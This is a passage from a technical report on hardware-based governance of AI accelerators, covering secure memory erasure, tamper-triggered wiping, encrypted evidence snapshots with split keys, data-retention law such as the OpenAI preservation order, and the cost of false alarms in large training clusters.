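| Cutting power to the building | Almost immediate | Power can return, but working memory is lost | Control of the electricity supply | Established technology, but only for known sites |
| Permanent disablement | Must act before the attacker can disconnect it, perhaps within milliseconds | No | Tamper sensors, battery and a destructive mechanism | Proposals; eight explosive trials with mixed results |

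## When and how should data in the chip be erased?

Secure erasure removes the data in a chip's memory, which stopping the chip or even destroying its processor does not do by itself. Erasure also destroys the unfinished job and possibly the evidence.

### What the data could reveal

When a check fails halfway through a job, the chip holds the job's intermediate state, which is the working data of an unfinished computation. Some of it is far more sensitive than the rest:

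| Data | What they are | What a thief could learn | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Numbers passing between the layers of a model | Parts of a prompt or answer | Customers |
| Cached context | Stored results that save the model from rereading the conversation | Possibly much of the conversation | Customers |
| Gradients | Corrections to the weights, computed from training examples | Sometimes the examples themselves | The developer and people in the training data |
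| Optimiser values | Running averages of past gradients | With the weights, enough to continue the training | The developer |
| Loaded weights | The model's learned numbers | The model itself | The developer |
| Session keys | Temporary keys that protect traffic to and from the chip | Any recorded traffic that they encrypted | Everyone who uses the chip |

One chip may hold only part of a model. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 GB and needs at least 13 chips with 80 GB each, so a thief with one chip gets at most 8% of the weights. A model with 70 billion weights would fit on one such chip.

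Even small amounts of leftover data can matter. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw in some GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination that let one program read what another had left in the GPU's local memory, a small, fast store beside the cores. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reports that an AMD graphics card leaked about 5.5 MB at a time, or about 181 MB over one query to a model with 7 billion weights, which was enough to reconstruct the chatbot's answer with high precision.

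Apple said its newer A17 and M3 processors contained fixes, Qualcomm patched some devices, and Imagination had released a fix the month before. AMD was still investigating its options. Nvidia confirmed that the flaw did not affect its GPUs, possibly because academics had found similar leaks in them years earlier. Programmers could protect themselves by clearing local memory at the end of every GPU program, but Trail of Bits warned that a compiler may delete the clearing instructions because their results are never used. It is safer for the hardware or its driver to clear the memory.

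### When erasure helps

Erasure is most useful when somebody opens a chip's enclosure while the chip is running, because the weights are then in memory and the attacker may be able to read them within seconds.

Simple theft makes erasing an accelerator's main memory less urgent, because a thief has to unplug the chip to carry it away, and this memory is volatile, so it loses its contents some time after the power goes off. A failed location check is therefore a poor trigger for wiping main memory. If the chip really has moved, that memory is probably empty already. Long-lived keys and any data on local drives may remain.

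Erasure does little against an operator who already has copies of the data. If the operator of the leased cluster trains a forbidden model and saves it to disk every hour, wiping the chips destroys at most an hour of work, along with any evidence in memory that the licensor could have used. Erasure is more useful for protecting the developer's weights if they arrive encrypted and only the chip can decrypt them. The operator then has no readable copy, and erasing the chip keeps the operator from getting one.

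An expired licence rarely justifies erasure, because expiry is not evidence that anyone is trying to read the memory. The chip can stall and keep its data. A longer stall leaves the weights exposed for longer, so the lease could set a limit, say a week, after which the chip wipes itself unless the licensor or the custodian extends the limit.

Routine erasure between customers is much less controversial, because the first customer has finished and wants nothing left behind.

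### Overwriting the memory

The most direct method is to write zeros over everything:

1. The chip stops all running programs, so that none of them can write new data.
2. It writes zeros to every address in main memory.
3. It clears the caches, local memory and registers, where copies of recent data remain.
4. It checks for errors and reports that it has finished.

At the 3 TB a second that Petrie and Aarne give for an H100's memory, step 2 would take a chip with 80 GB at least

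80 GB ÷ 3,000 GB a second ≈ 0.027 seconds, or 27 ms.

All 1,000 leased chips could do this at once, so wiping the whole cluster would take no longer than wiping one chip. Each chip has to generate the zeros itself, though, because the wipe would take about 0.6 seconds if the host computer sent them over the slower 128 GB-a-second connection.

Overwriting the data once is enough. The July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a US government guide, advises against the old practice of overwriting hard drives many times because it adds very little protection. It also notes that overwriting doesn't work on damaged media. An attacker who breaks the memory controller before the overwrite starts, or cuts the power 10 ms into it, could leave more than half of the data untouched.

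### Cutting the power

Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the chip keeps refreshing it. Cutting the power therefore eventually erases the data, even if the processor has failed. According to BitRaser's *What is Media Sanitization as per NIST?*, published by a company that sells erasure software, the previous edition of the US guide accepted removing power as a way to sanitise this kind of memory.

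The necessary waiting time is hard to determine because the charge fades gradually and lasts longer in the cold. An attacker could chill the chip and restore power before the data had gone. The July draft leaves methods for particular technologies out of its scope and sets no waiting time. A manufacturer would have to measure the decay on its own memory at the lowest temperature an attacker could plausibly reach. Unlike the memory modules in an ordinary server, an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the processor, so a thief cannot simply pull it out and plug it into another machine.

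The chip also needs a mechanism to keep the power off for the full period, and it cannot report anything while it is off. If the chip survives, it should overwrite its memory when it restarts, in case some data remain.

### Destroying the key

The fastest method requires preparation:

1. Before any data arrive, the chip generates a random key and keeps it in a small protected store.
2. The chip encrypts everything it writes to main memory and decrypts it again when it reads it.
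3. To erase the memory, the chip destroys the key and every copy of it.
4. The encrypted data remain, but nobody can read them.

A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes, or one part in 2.5 billion of an 80 GB memory. The chip still has to clear the unencrypted data in its caches and registers. If those hold 50 MB, clearing them at 3 TB a second would take about 17 microseconds.

The price is constant encryption. The 11% of an H100's computing power that Petrie and Aarne estimate for this assumes no dedicated encryption circuits and roughly 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte:

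(3 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 11%.

About a third of that work is checking whether anyone has altered the data. Erasure alone does not need this check, and the figure would be about 8% without it.

*CloakLM*, by contrast, calls the overhead of encrypting HBM prohibitive, because a model reads its weights at every step and cannot tolerate delay. Petrie and Aarne's 11% is not fully comparable, because it covers computing power but not delay. They note that when data move between chips, a chip can do most of the encryption work before the data arrive, which leaves only a quick final step. Someone would have to build this for HBM to settle whether the overhead is prohibitive. Ordinary server processors already encrypt their main memory in hardware, but at much lower bandwidth.

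Separate keys would also allow partial erasure. The chip could use one key to encrypt the weights and a different key for each customer's conversations, then destroy only the keys for the data at risk. Chandramouli and Hibbard recognise this use but prefer to sanitise the whole device where possible, because data may have spread beyond the area that a key protects.

| Method | Time for 80 GB | What it needs | Main weakness |
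|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | At least 27 ms | Power and a working chip | An attacker can interrupt it |
| Cutting power | Depends on the memory and its temperature | A way to keep the power off | Cold slows the decay |
| Destroying the key | Probably well under 1 ms | Memory encrypted from the start | Costs performance; a surviving copy of the key undoes it |

### What confidential GPUs do now

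Destroying a key cannot erase the main memory (HBM) of Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs, because they do not encrypt it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how an H100 handles data in confidential mode, where the GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, a protected zone on the host's processor. Data travel between the two in encrypted form, but the GPU decrypts them on arrival and stores them unencrypted in HBM. A firewall stops the host from reading the protected part of this memory. *CloakLM* describes the same arrangement on the newer Blackwell generation.

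The firewall keeps out software, but Nvidia does not claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the HBM. Gu and colleagues consider those attacks difficult and likely to ruin the chip, but a state that wanted the weights might accept the risk. On Hopper systems with several GPUs, data also travels between the GPUs unencrypted, for speed.

The H100 does overwrite memory when a program releases it:

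1. The driver divides the released memory into chunks and writes a command to erase each one.
2. It signs the commands with a key reserved for this purpose.
3. A security processor on the GPU checks the signatures and fills the memory with zeros.
4. After the last chunk, the GPU flushes its caches and signals that it has finished.

Nvidia's patents also describe a reset in which the GPU deletes all its session keys and wipes its memory before the host can see that memory again. Together these measures protect one customer's data from the next customer. They are less suited to responding to a licence violation, because the driver on the host starts the overwriting, and whoever controls the host can stop the driver. A licensing system that relied on erasure would need a trigger on the chip.

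### What the standards require

Two US standards cover much of this ground. The first is NIST's Special Publication 800-88, the guide that Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote. It is aimed at federal agencies but other organisations may use it. The July draft defines three levels of sanitisation:

- *Clear* protects against simple recovery through the device's normal interface.
- *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, but may leave the device usable.
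- *Destroy* gives the same protection and leaves the device unable to store data.

Stolen weights could be valuable enough for someone to try recovering them in a laboratory, so an accelerator holding them should meet the purge level. Destroying an encryption key can qualify as purging, but only if the device encrypted all the sensitive data before storing them. The method is therefore unsuitable if encryption was switched on after sensitive data had reached the device. The owner must also eliminate every copy of the key and of any keys that encrypt it. Backup copies held elsewhere are a particular concern.

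The final version of NIST's "Guidelines for Media Sanitization" (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. According to BitRaser, the new guidelines cover RAM and require cryptography of at least 128-bit strength. For most techniques other than key destruction, they now refer readers to IEEE 2883, an industry standard, or to National Security Agency specifications (NIST, 2025).

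The definitions fit accelerator memory well, but the procedures fit it less well. The guide mainly concerns equipment that an organisation is about to reuse, sell or throw away, and the July draft tells most organisations to concentrate on storage that keeps its contents without power. The guide assumes that the owner wants the data gone and has time to choose a method, but the person with physical access to a licensed chip may be trying to save the data.

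FIPS 140-3, the US standard for hardware and software that handles cryptographic keys, covers a situation closer to an emergency. It requires zeroisation, the erasure of "sensitive security parameters". atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020) explains that these include both critical parameters, such as secret keys, and public ones. According to the summary of the standard in AMD's *Physical Security*, a device that detects tampering should immediately zeroise any of these parameters that it holds unprotected. Level 4, the highest, extends tamper detection and response to the entire enclosure. It also requires protection against deliberately induced faults and abnormal operating conditions, such as extreme temperatures or voltages.

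FIPS 140-3 protects keys but not model weights. If a chip encrypts its memory, zeroising one key makes 80 GB of weights unreadable, so the standard covers the essential step. An H100 does not encrypt its HBM, so it could zeroise every session key and still leave the weights readable there.

### Erasing when someone opens the enclosure

Tamper-triggered erasure needs sensors that notice the intrusion, power to act on it, and a wipe that finishes before the attacker reaches the data.

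Petrie and Aarne describe several kinds of sensor. A long conductor can wind back and forth through the enclosure wall, so that a drill or probe changes its capacitance, its ability to hold charge. A conductive mesh changes its resistance when someone cuts it. A radio signal inside the enclosure changes when an object enters, although tests of that prototype had used only metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, sudden voltage changes and rapid heating or cooling. Detecting rapid temperature changes would also help against an attacker who tries to chill the memory. Each sensor should be able to start the erasure on its own, because an attacker could disable a single central alarm.

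Destroying a 32-byte key takes hardly any power, but overwriting the memory takes much more than the battery-backed sensors use. Nvidia's B200 uses up to 1,200 watts, and running at that level for 27 ms would take about 32 joules. An AA battery stores hundreds of times as much energy but could not release it nearly fast enough, so the enclosure would need capacitors or a larger supply.

The harder problem is erasing the data in time. Some attacks leave the chip about a millisecond, in which it could overwrite 3 GB, less than 4% of its memory. Overwriting may still be fast enough against an attacker who has to drill through a wall and then attach instruments. Against the fastest attacks, the chip probably needs encrypted memory. Without it, the chip should at least destroy its keys first and then overwrite the most sensitive data.

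Petrie and Aarne suggest locking a chip's firmware with a key derived from its enclosure, and such a key could protect stored data too. A circuit calculates the key from tiny random differences that manufacturing leaves in the mesh, an arrangement called a physically unclonable function (PUF). It needs no battery, but it is slow and leaves a copy of the key in the chip's registers, which breaking the mesh does not remove. An enclosure key therefore suits data on a switched-off chip better than data on a running one. Designers could arrange the mesh so that nobody can reach those registers without first destroying the mesh.

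Products of this kind exist for much smaller devices. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes security modules wrapped in a foil that triggers erasure when it detects a mechanical, chemical or physical intrusion. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four such products on sale with the top rating under the FIPS 140 programme, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

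An accelerator is harder to seal than a security module because it gives off so much heat. Coolant or air has to pass through the enclosure wall, and an attacker could get in through any opening. Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing the air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. The enclosure would still have to work next to a hot processor for years without false alarms from its sensors.

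### What a wipe misses

Copies of the data are usually spread well beyond the accelerator, and the host computer's memory is the first place to check. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested consumer software for running language models by planting traceable markers in prompts. Although the GPU did the computing, the host's memory held nine recoverable markers straight after a request and all 16 after two more requests. The study found none in the areas it examined once the server program had ended, so closing the program may help a good deal. Clearing the memory while the program ran substantially reduced the leftover data but did not restore confidentiality.

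Erasure should work better in a data centre that uses confidential virtual machines, because the host's processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate temporary key. Destroying that key would make any data left in the memory unreadable.

A bigger problem is that a popular model may run on hundreds of the leased chips at once, so wiping the one whose sensor tripped leaves all the other copies in place. Wiping every chip would protect the weights but shut down the whole service. The chips also share keys in the network that Petrie and Aarne propose, where each one encrypts its outgoing data with a single session key and gives that key to every chip that receives the data. After a break-in, the other chips should replace any keys they shared with the opened chip, or the attacker might use a stolen key to read or forge their messages.

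Wiping the chip does not erase the files on disk, which include the original weights, saved copies of a training run, and any memory snapshots that the operator keeps for auditors. The developer can encrypt these files and withhold the key from the operator, so that they are useless without an approved chip. A backup of the key lets the developer recover its own work, but anyone who obtains the backup could also decrypt the files.

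### Proving that the data are gone

Erasure is ordinarily proved with a certificate. Under the final US guide, according to BitRaser, the certificate records the device's serial number, the erasure method, the tool and the people who checked the result. A customer may accept this from a reputable data centre, but a licensor who suspects the operator of lying needs evidence from the hardware.

The chip could sign a statement that it wiped its memory at a certain time, but current hardware does not do this. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's security processor sends its completion signal without protection, so an attacker on the host could tamper with it and perhaps make the driver treat an unfinished wipe as complete. The GPU's signed attestation report covers firmware and configuration but not the contents of memory, so it cannot confirm the wipe either.

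If the chip still works, the licensor can test the memory directly with a method known as a proof of secure erasure:

1. A trusted computer beside the server sends the chip 80 GB of random data, which overwrite everything in its memory.
2. The trusted computer then sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip returns a hash of that number together with the full contents of its memory.
4. The trusted computer works out the same hash and compares the two.

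A chip that secretly kept 10 GB of weights would have no room for 10 GB of the random data, which cannot be compressed, so it could not calculate the right hash. Sending the data at 128 GB a second would take about 0.6 seconds. The test works only if the trusted computer has the correct figure for the chip's memory size and the chip cannot store data elsewhere, such as on the host, during the test.

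Erasure is harder to prove when the chip destroys a key. The encrypted data are still there, and no inspection can rule out a second copy of the key. The licensor has to rely on the chip's design, and in particular on evidence that the key could never leave the chip. Neither kind of proof can show that nobody copied the data before the wipe.

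## How can evidence survive if the data must be destroyed?

The memory that an investigator wants to keep may also hold model weights and conversations whose owners want no copy to survive. A possible compromise is to make an encrypted copy that no single party can open, then erase the original. But during a break-in, there may not be time to make the copy.

### Why a hash is not enough

The easiest evidence to keep is a hash of the memory, but a hash is only useful for checking data that somebody can still produce. Suppose the chip hashes its 80 GB of memory, signs the hash and erases the data. If the licensor asks a month later what the memory held, the operator can truthfully reply that the data no longer exist. The hash proves that the chip held something, but nobody can recover the contents from it.

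A hash is more useful when somebody can recreate the data. Weights don't change while a chip is serving a model, so the chip could hash them separately from the rest of its memory. If this hash matches that of the approved model, loaded in the same layout, the chip was holding the permitted weights. A mismatch would not show what the chip held instead. Recreating cached context would require the customers' prompts, and recreating gradients would require an exact rerun of the training.

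Hashing the memory in small blocks also helps. An 80 GB memory split into 1 MB blocks gives 80,000 hashes, which take up about 2.6 MB. The chip can sign a single hash of that list. The parties could then examine one disputed block without opening the rest, and if one block were damaged, the others would still be usable as evidence.

### A possible sequence

The sequence below combines components that different groups have published. The combination is hypothetical. Suppose the workload check fails on chip 0417:

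1. The chip stalls the job and keeps its state in memory.
2. It signs an event record and sends it to the licensor.
3. It hashes its memory block by block and signs the result.
4. It encrypts a snapshot of the memory with a new random key and splits the key into shares for several parties.
5. It sends the snapshot to storage and waits for signed confirmation that the whole file and all the shares have arrived.
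6. It erases its memory and its own copy of the key.
7. It signs a statement that the erasure is complete, which includes the hash from step 3.

Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor should accept new rules only if enough of the authorised parties have signed them, so that no single party can impose rules alone. Steps 4 and 5 apply the same principle to opening a snapshot.

The usual way to split a key is a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In its simplest form it uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and numbers wrap round at 11 as they would on an eleven-hour clock. The chip picks a random slope, say 5, and calculates three points:

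- 7 + 5 × 1 = 12, which wraps round to 1
- 7 + 5 × 2 = 17, which wraps round to 6
- 7 + 5 × 3 = 22, which wraps round to 0

Each party receives one point. Any two parties can combine their points to draw the line and see that it starts at 7, but one point alone fits every possible key equally well. The same method works for a real key, which would be a 256-bit number.

On the leased cluster, the three shares could go to the licensor, the developer and an independent trustee, such as a court-appointed expert. The operator gets none because it is a suspect. If any two shares were enough to open the snapshot, the licensor and the trustee could open it even if the developer refused, which matters if the developer ordered the forbidden training. The developer therefore has to trust the trustee. Requiring all three shares would give the developer a veto, and losing any one share would make the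 evidence unreadable. Under either rule, the parties should send their shares to the secure facility that examines the data, so that none of them holds the whole key.

### How long a snapshot takes

An H100 could send out all 80 GB of its memory in about 0.6 seconds at 128 GB a second, the speed of its connection to the wider network. Existing tools are much slower. They are designed to save a program so that it can resume later, perhaps on another machine. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) combines two of them. Nvidia's cuda-checkpoint blocks new GPU commands, waits for current ones to finish and copies the GPU's memory into the host's. An open-source program called CRIU then saves everything to disk. In a test on an H100 training a model with 8 billion weights, saving the job, including 54 GB of GPU memory, took 77.4 seconds, and restoring it took 38.8 seconds. Writing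 to the test machine's hard disks accounted for about 47 seconds of the save.

Finn, in *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts*, found another cause of delay. On a consumer graphics card, cuda-checkpoint spent most of its time preparing host memory to receive the copy. Setting that memory aside beforehand made saving about five times as fast.

| Method | Measured | Estimated time for 80 GB |
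|---|---|---|
| CRIUgpu, saving to disk | 54 GB in 77.4 seconds (H100) | 115 seconds |
| CRIUgpu, copying to host memory only | 58 GB in about 28 seconds (H100) | 39 seconds |
| Finn, before tuning | 9 GB in 2.7 seconds (RTX 4090) | 24 seconds |
| Finn, with memory set aside | 9 GB in 0.54 seconds (RTX 4090) | 5 seconds |
| Connection at full speed | Calculation only | 0.6 seconds |

The estimates assume that time grows in proportion to the data. *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also describes a capture method that saves GPU state in 72% less time than Nvidia's tool.

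A program can sometimes keep running during most of the copy. *ParallelGPUOS* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that paused a program for less than a millisecond, then copied its memory while it ran, saving the old version of any data the program was about to change. The system also cut the pause for moving a model with 13 billion weights to another machine from 7.9 seconds to 0.4 seconds. An honest operator would hardly notice such a snapshot. However, the system intercepts the program's GPU commands on the host, where a dishonest operator could interfere.

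Some of the quickest snapshot methods leave out data an investigator needs. Nvidia reduced a snapshot of a small model on a B200 from about 190 GiB to 6 GiB by leaving out the space for cached context. This works because Nvidia takes the snapshot before the model has served anyone, while that space is still empty. During an investigation, the cached context may be the only record of what the model was doing.

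### Sampling a large cluster

The leased cluster's 1,000 chips hold 80 TB between them. For 100,000 chips the total is

100,000 × 80 GB = 8 PB.

Storing the data is affordable, since 8 PB would cost about €143,000 at the hard drive price that Cankaya and colleagues assume. Moving it is harder, because an outside connection that carried 100 GB a second would need about 22 hours, and the weights would stay exposed in each stalled chip until its data had been moved.

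A large training run leaves traces on many chips. If a forbidden job occupies 10% of the chips, a random sample of 44 has about a 99% chance of including at least one that the job used, by the same calculation as for random log checks. Snapshots of those 44 chips take up 3.5 TB, less than a two-thousandth of the data from all the chips, and expose far fewer customers' conversations. The licensor should choose the sample only after the stall, so that the operator cannot clear those chips first.

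A snapshot from one chip may contain only a small part of a model, but gradients and optimiser values in it would still be strong evidence of training. To identify the model, the investigator might need snapshots from every chip it is split across.

Saving only what has changed since the last snapshot would also reduce the volume. Zeng and colleagues report that this made their snapshots 87% smaller. But standard tools cannot yet do it for GPU memory. *Enabling Incremental Checkpointing for GPU Workloads* (Stoyanov, 2026) explains that every page looks modified after the copy to host memory, so CRIU saves everything again.

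### Where the sequence can fail

The chip has to stop its cores before it starts hashing. CRIUgpu waits ten seconds by default for current GPU work to finish, then aborts and tries to restore the previous state, so a suspect could block it by running a GPU program that takes longer. Cutting off the chip's data isn't enough either, because a program could detect the interruption and overwrite its own memory with noise in about 27 milliseconds.

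The chip must calculate the hash before the data leave it. Finn showed why with a small program that kept a counter on the GPU. While the saved copy was in ordinary host memory, he changed the counter to 424242. The tool loaded the altered copy without an error, and the program continued from 424243. An operator who controls the host could replace a forbidden model in the same way, and a hash taken afterwards would match the replacement instead of the original model.

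A protected model may run in confidential mode, where Nvidia does not support snapshots. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing* warns that a malicious infrastructure owner could use live migration, a closely related technique, to move a customer's data to its own machine. A snapshot for investigators would need firmware that encrypts it only for the holders of the key shares.

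Jobs that use several GPUs are harder to snapshot. *Foundry* (2026) notes that Nvidia's tool does not support memory shared between programs, so it cannot be applied directly to a model spread over several GPUs. In *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026) worked around this limit on eight-GPU servers by recording the shared connections, removing them before the snapshot and rebuilding them afterwards. An investigator who only wants to read the memory could skip the rebuilding, but all the chips would have to stop at the same point in the job, or their snapshots might be inconsistent with one another.

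A suspected operator who controls the disks cannot read the encrypted snapshot, and if they change it, it will no longer match its hash. They can still delete it and blame a disk failure. At least one copy should therefore be stored at a site the operator does not control, and the licensor should occasionally ask for randomly chosen blocks to confirm that the snapshot still exists.

The operator might also block the transfer, so that confirmation never comes and the weights stay in memory. The chip therefore needs a deadline, perhaps ten minutes, after which it erases the data anyway and records that the snapshot is missing. The agreement has to treat an unexplained missing snapshot about as severely as the suspected breach, because otherwise a guilty operator would benefit from blocking the transfer.

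An attestation that chip 0417 is empty does not cover the snapshot, which still contains the data. Once the investigation is over, the parties have to destroy the key shares. If any two of the three shares can open the snapshot, destroying two is enough to make it permanently unreadable.

### When there is no time

Some physical attacks leave the chip about a millisecond to respond. In that time it could send out 128 MB, less than 0.2% of its 80 GB memory. Finding and saving only the recent changes would also take too long. The system in *Concordia* (2026) takes about 0.6 milliseconds to find and save a few changed pages in a 256 MB region. At that rate, searching all 80 GB would take about 0.17 seconds.

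The useful evidence therefore has to exist before the attack. If the chip regularly commits to random snapshots, as Shavit proposes, the licensor still has the earlier hashes after an emergency wipe, and the operator should have matching copies of the snapshots. The only evidence of the tampering itself may be a short signed record or a missing heartbeat.

A chip that encrypted its main memory could instead send out shares of its memory key at the start of each session. When a sensor tripped, the chip would destroy its own copy of the key and clear its caches, but leave the encrypted contents in place. The attacker could not read the memory, but the share-holders could recover it as long as the power stayed on. This would be quick enough, but anyone could destroy the evidence by cutting the power. Shares of a working key would also always exist outside the chip, a risk the developer may reject.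 Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs could not use this option because their main memory is unencrypted.

### Duties to delete and duties to keep

The operator may break the law by keeping a snapshot or by erasing it. Four sets of rules illustrate the problem:

| Rule | Duty | What it might cover here |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 5 and 17 | Keep personal data no longer than necessary, and erase them on request in many cases | Customers' conversations in memory, logs and snapshots |
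| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months | Logs of the AI system, but not an image of the chip's memory |
| US Export Administration Regulations, Part 762 | Keep records of covered transactions for five years | Sales, transfers and perhaps location reports |
| US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) | Courts may penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information for litigation | Event records, logs and possibly snapshots |

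The AI Act's logging duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so an operator should check the current date for its type of system.

An encrypted snapshot is still subject to the GDPR, because the holders of the key shares can decrypt it together. Article 17 allows a company to refuse erasure when it needs the data for legal claims, or when EU or national law requires the company to keep the data. A company would find it hard to justify keeping every snapshot in case of a future dispute, but it would have a much better case for keeping one encrypted snapshot, from one failed check, until a fixed date.

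US rules favour preserving the data. Once a government agency has asked for an export record, the company may not destroy it without the agency's written permission. Under Rule 37(e), the duty to preserve information begins when a party should expect litigation, and a serious violation signal could trigger it. A court can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to assume that the lost data were damaging, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the data. An automatic wipe that the parties agreed on beforehand, for a stated security reason, would probably be easier to defend than one that the operator ordered after learning of the alert.

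### The OpenAI preservation order

OpenAI faced this conflict in 2025, when the *New York Times* and other publishers suing it for copyright infringement wanted it to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally delete. In January the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve them all and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. On 13 May she noted that the company had still not said whether it would do so, and ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where users or privacy laws called for deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

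The purpose was to learn whether the deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to the legal news service MLex in *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). An investigator of AI chips would have the same worry, because an operator who erases selectively will erase the most incriminating material first.

The court first declined to reconsider or narrow the order (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*), but later reduced in stages what OpenAI had to keep. In August Wang approved a plan to sample the chats marked for deletion (MLex, *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge*, 2025). In October the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern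 District of New York, 2025) ended the general duty from 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs for accounts linked to a list of named websites.

The dispute concerned stored text, which is much easier to sort than a chip's memory. OpenAI could separate the European data because it could tell where each request came from. A raw memory snapshot mixes many customers' data under one key. If the chip instead encrypted each region's or customer's data with a separate key, a later ruling could require the parties to destroy some keys and keep the rest. The chip would need a record of whose data is stored where, and current capture tools do not make one.

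### Which signals justify erasing first?

Erasure helps much more against an intruder than against an operator who already has the data, so whether the chip should copy evidence before erasing depends mainly on who could gain access during the copying.

| Signal | What to do first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expired or missing licence | Neither: stall and sign an event record | It is weak evidence of wrongdoing, and the job can resume |
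| Licence for another chip | Neither: sign an event record | The file and the device ID are the evidence |
| Inconsistent meters, with the enclosure intact | Preserve | The memory may show what work the meters missed |
| Failed location check | Neither while the chip stays powered; if it has lost power, erase any remaining keys | Main memory is probably empty after a move |
| Forbidden workload | Preserve, with a deadline for erasure | The memory is the best evidence, and the operator often has the data already |
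| Physical tampering | Erase | The attacker may need only milliseconds |

Erasing first is less disruptive when the chip is serving a model than when it is training one. In tests by Saereesitthipitak and colleagues, eight-GPU servers recovered from a prepared snapshot in 22 to 55 seconds, even when they had to reload the weights. The software can rebuild a customer's cached context by running the prompt again. A training run, however, loses all progress since its last saved copy.

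If chips erase their memory when tampered with, a guilty operator could destroy evidence by drilling into a chip's enclosure once the licensor began to ask questions about a training run. A tamper signal should therefore make the opened chip erase its memory and the other chips on the same job stall and save theirs. To destroy all the evidence, the operator would then have to break into every chip at almost the same moment, which would be hard to pass off as an accident.

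## What does a false alarm cost, and how strong should the response be?

A faulty sensor that makes a chip stall or erase its memory harms an honest operator. The harm is greatest in big training runs, where one stopped chip usually stops all the others.

### How one chip stops a training run

Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning the chips add their gradients together after every step and all wait for the slowest chip.

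Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe how Meta restarts a job after a GPU fails:

1. The software stops the whole job and finds a replacement GPU. This can take up to five minutes, or much less if a spare is waiting.
2. All the GPUs reconnect to one another. This took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000.
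3. The GPUs load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training run.
4. Training resumes, but the first step can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

With 100,000 GPUs, the restart takes up to 10 minutes. The job also loses any progress since the last checkpoint, which is 5 minutes of work on average if the operator saves one every 10 minutes. Each stop therefore delays the job by up to about 15 minutes on average.

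Now suppose that each chip raises one false alarm in ten years, which sounds very reliable. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have

100,000 ÷ (10 × 365) ≈ 27 false alarms a day,

and at 15 minutes each they would take up 405 minutes, or 28% of the day. On the leased cluster of 1,000 chips, the same rate means 100 false alarms a year and a loss of 25 hours, or only 0.3% of the time.

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept a 1–2% rise in costs ordinarily, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported the scheme. Losing 28% of the day raises the cost of each productive hour by 39%. The increase would stay within 5% only if each chip raised a false alarm no more than about once in 60 years.

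Throttling one chip to one-fifth speed can still slow the whole job to about one-fifth speed, because the other chips wait for its gradients. Ordinary faults already have this effect. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, notes that a component can keep working at reduced speed for thousands of training steps, which makes it a long-term bottleneck.

A stall avoids a restart only if the licensor releases the chip before the communication software times out. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as 30 or 60 minutes for Nvidia's library. However, ByteDance's own software starts looking for the cause after 10 minutes without network traffic. Without a warning from the licence hardware, it could classify a stalled chip as broken and end the job.

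### How often large clusters fail anyway

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and the paper attributes about 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. The 419 unexpected interruptions work out to one per GPU every 5.8 years, so the hypothetical licence check, with one false alarm in ten years, is more reliable than the equipment around it.

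Bigger clusters fail more often simply because they have more parts. *MCCL* cites an estimate for network links that each last five years on average. With 100,000 of them, the first failure would probably come within half an hour. More recent reports show how much recovery times differ:

| Training run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup and partners | 480 | 56 hours of training | Median downtime of 1.9 hours with automatic restarts, 3.3 hours with manual ones |
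| Meta, production job | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours, assuming eight GPUs per server | 95–97% of the time productive |
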